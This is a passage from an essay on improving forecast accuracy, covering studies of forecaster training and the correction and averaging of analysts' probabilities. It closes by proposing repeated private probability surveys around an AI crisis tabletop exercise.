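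Training also helps. In the forecasting tournament for American intelligence that Tetlock's team won, researchers randomly assigned some participants to learn scenario thinking and others to learn probability. The scenario training included a warning about probabilities that add up to more than one. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that both kinds of training improved accuracy. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) later estimated that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of the tournament. The forecasters could research the questions and update their forecasts, and the answers were usually available within a year.

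The largest improvement came from correcting people's estimates afterwards. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) gave intelligence analysts a problem with a correct numerical answer. Analysts who used a standard method for comparing rival hypotheses were slightly less accurate than those who used no set method. But when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 per cent. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by a frightening story the whole group has just heard.

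For that reason, organisers of an AI exercise could ask each player privately for a probability before the game, at the end, and a month later. Some groups could play a different crisis and answer the same questions, to help separate the effect of the story from the effect of spending an afternoon thinking about AI. If estimates jumped after the game and then fell back, ministers would know not to set a budget on the day of the exercise.
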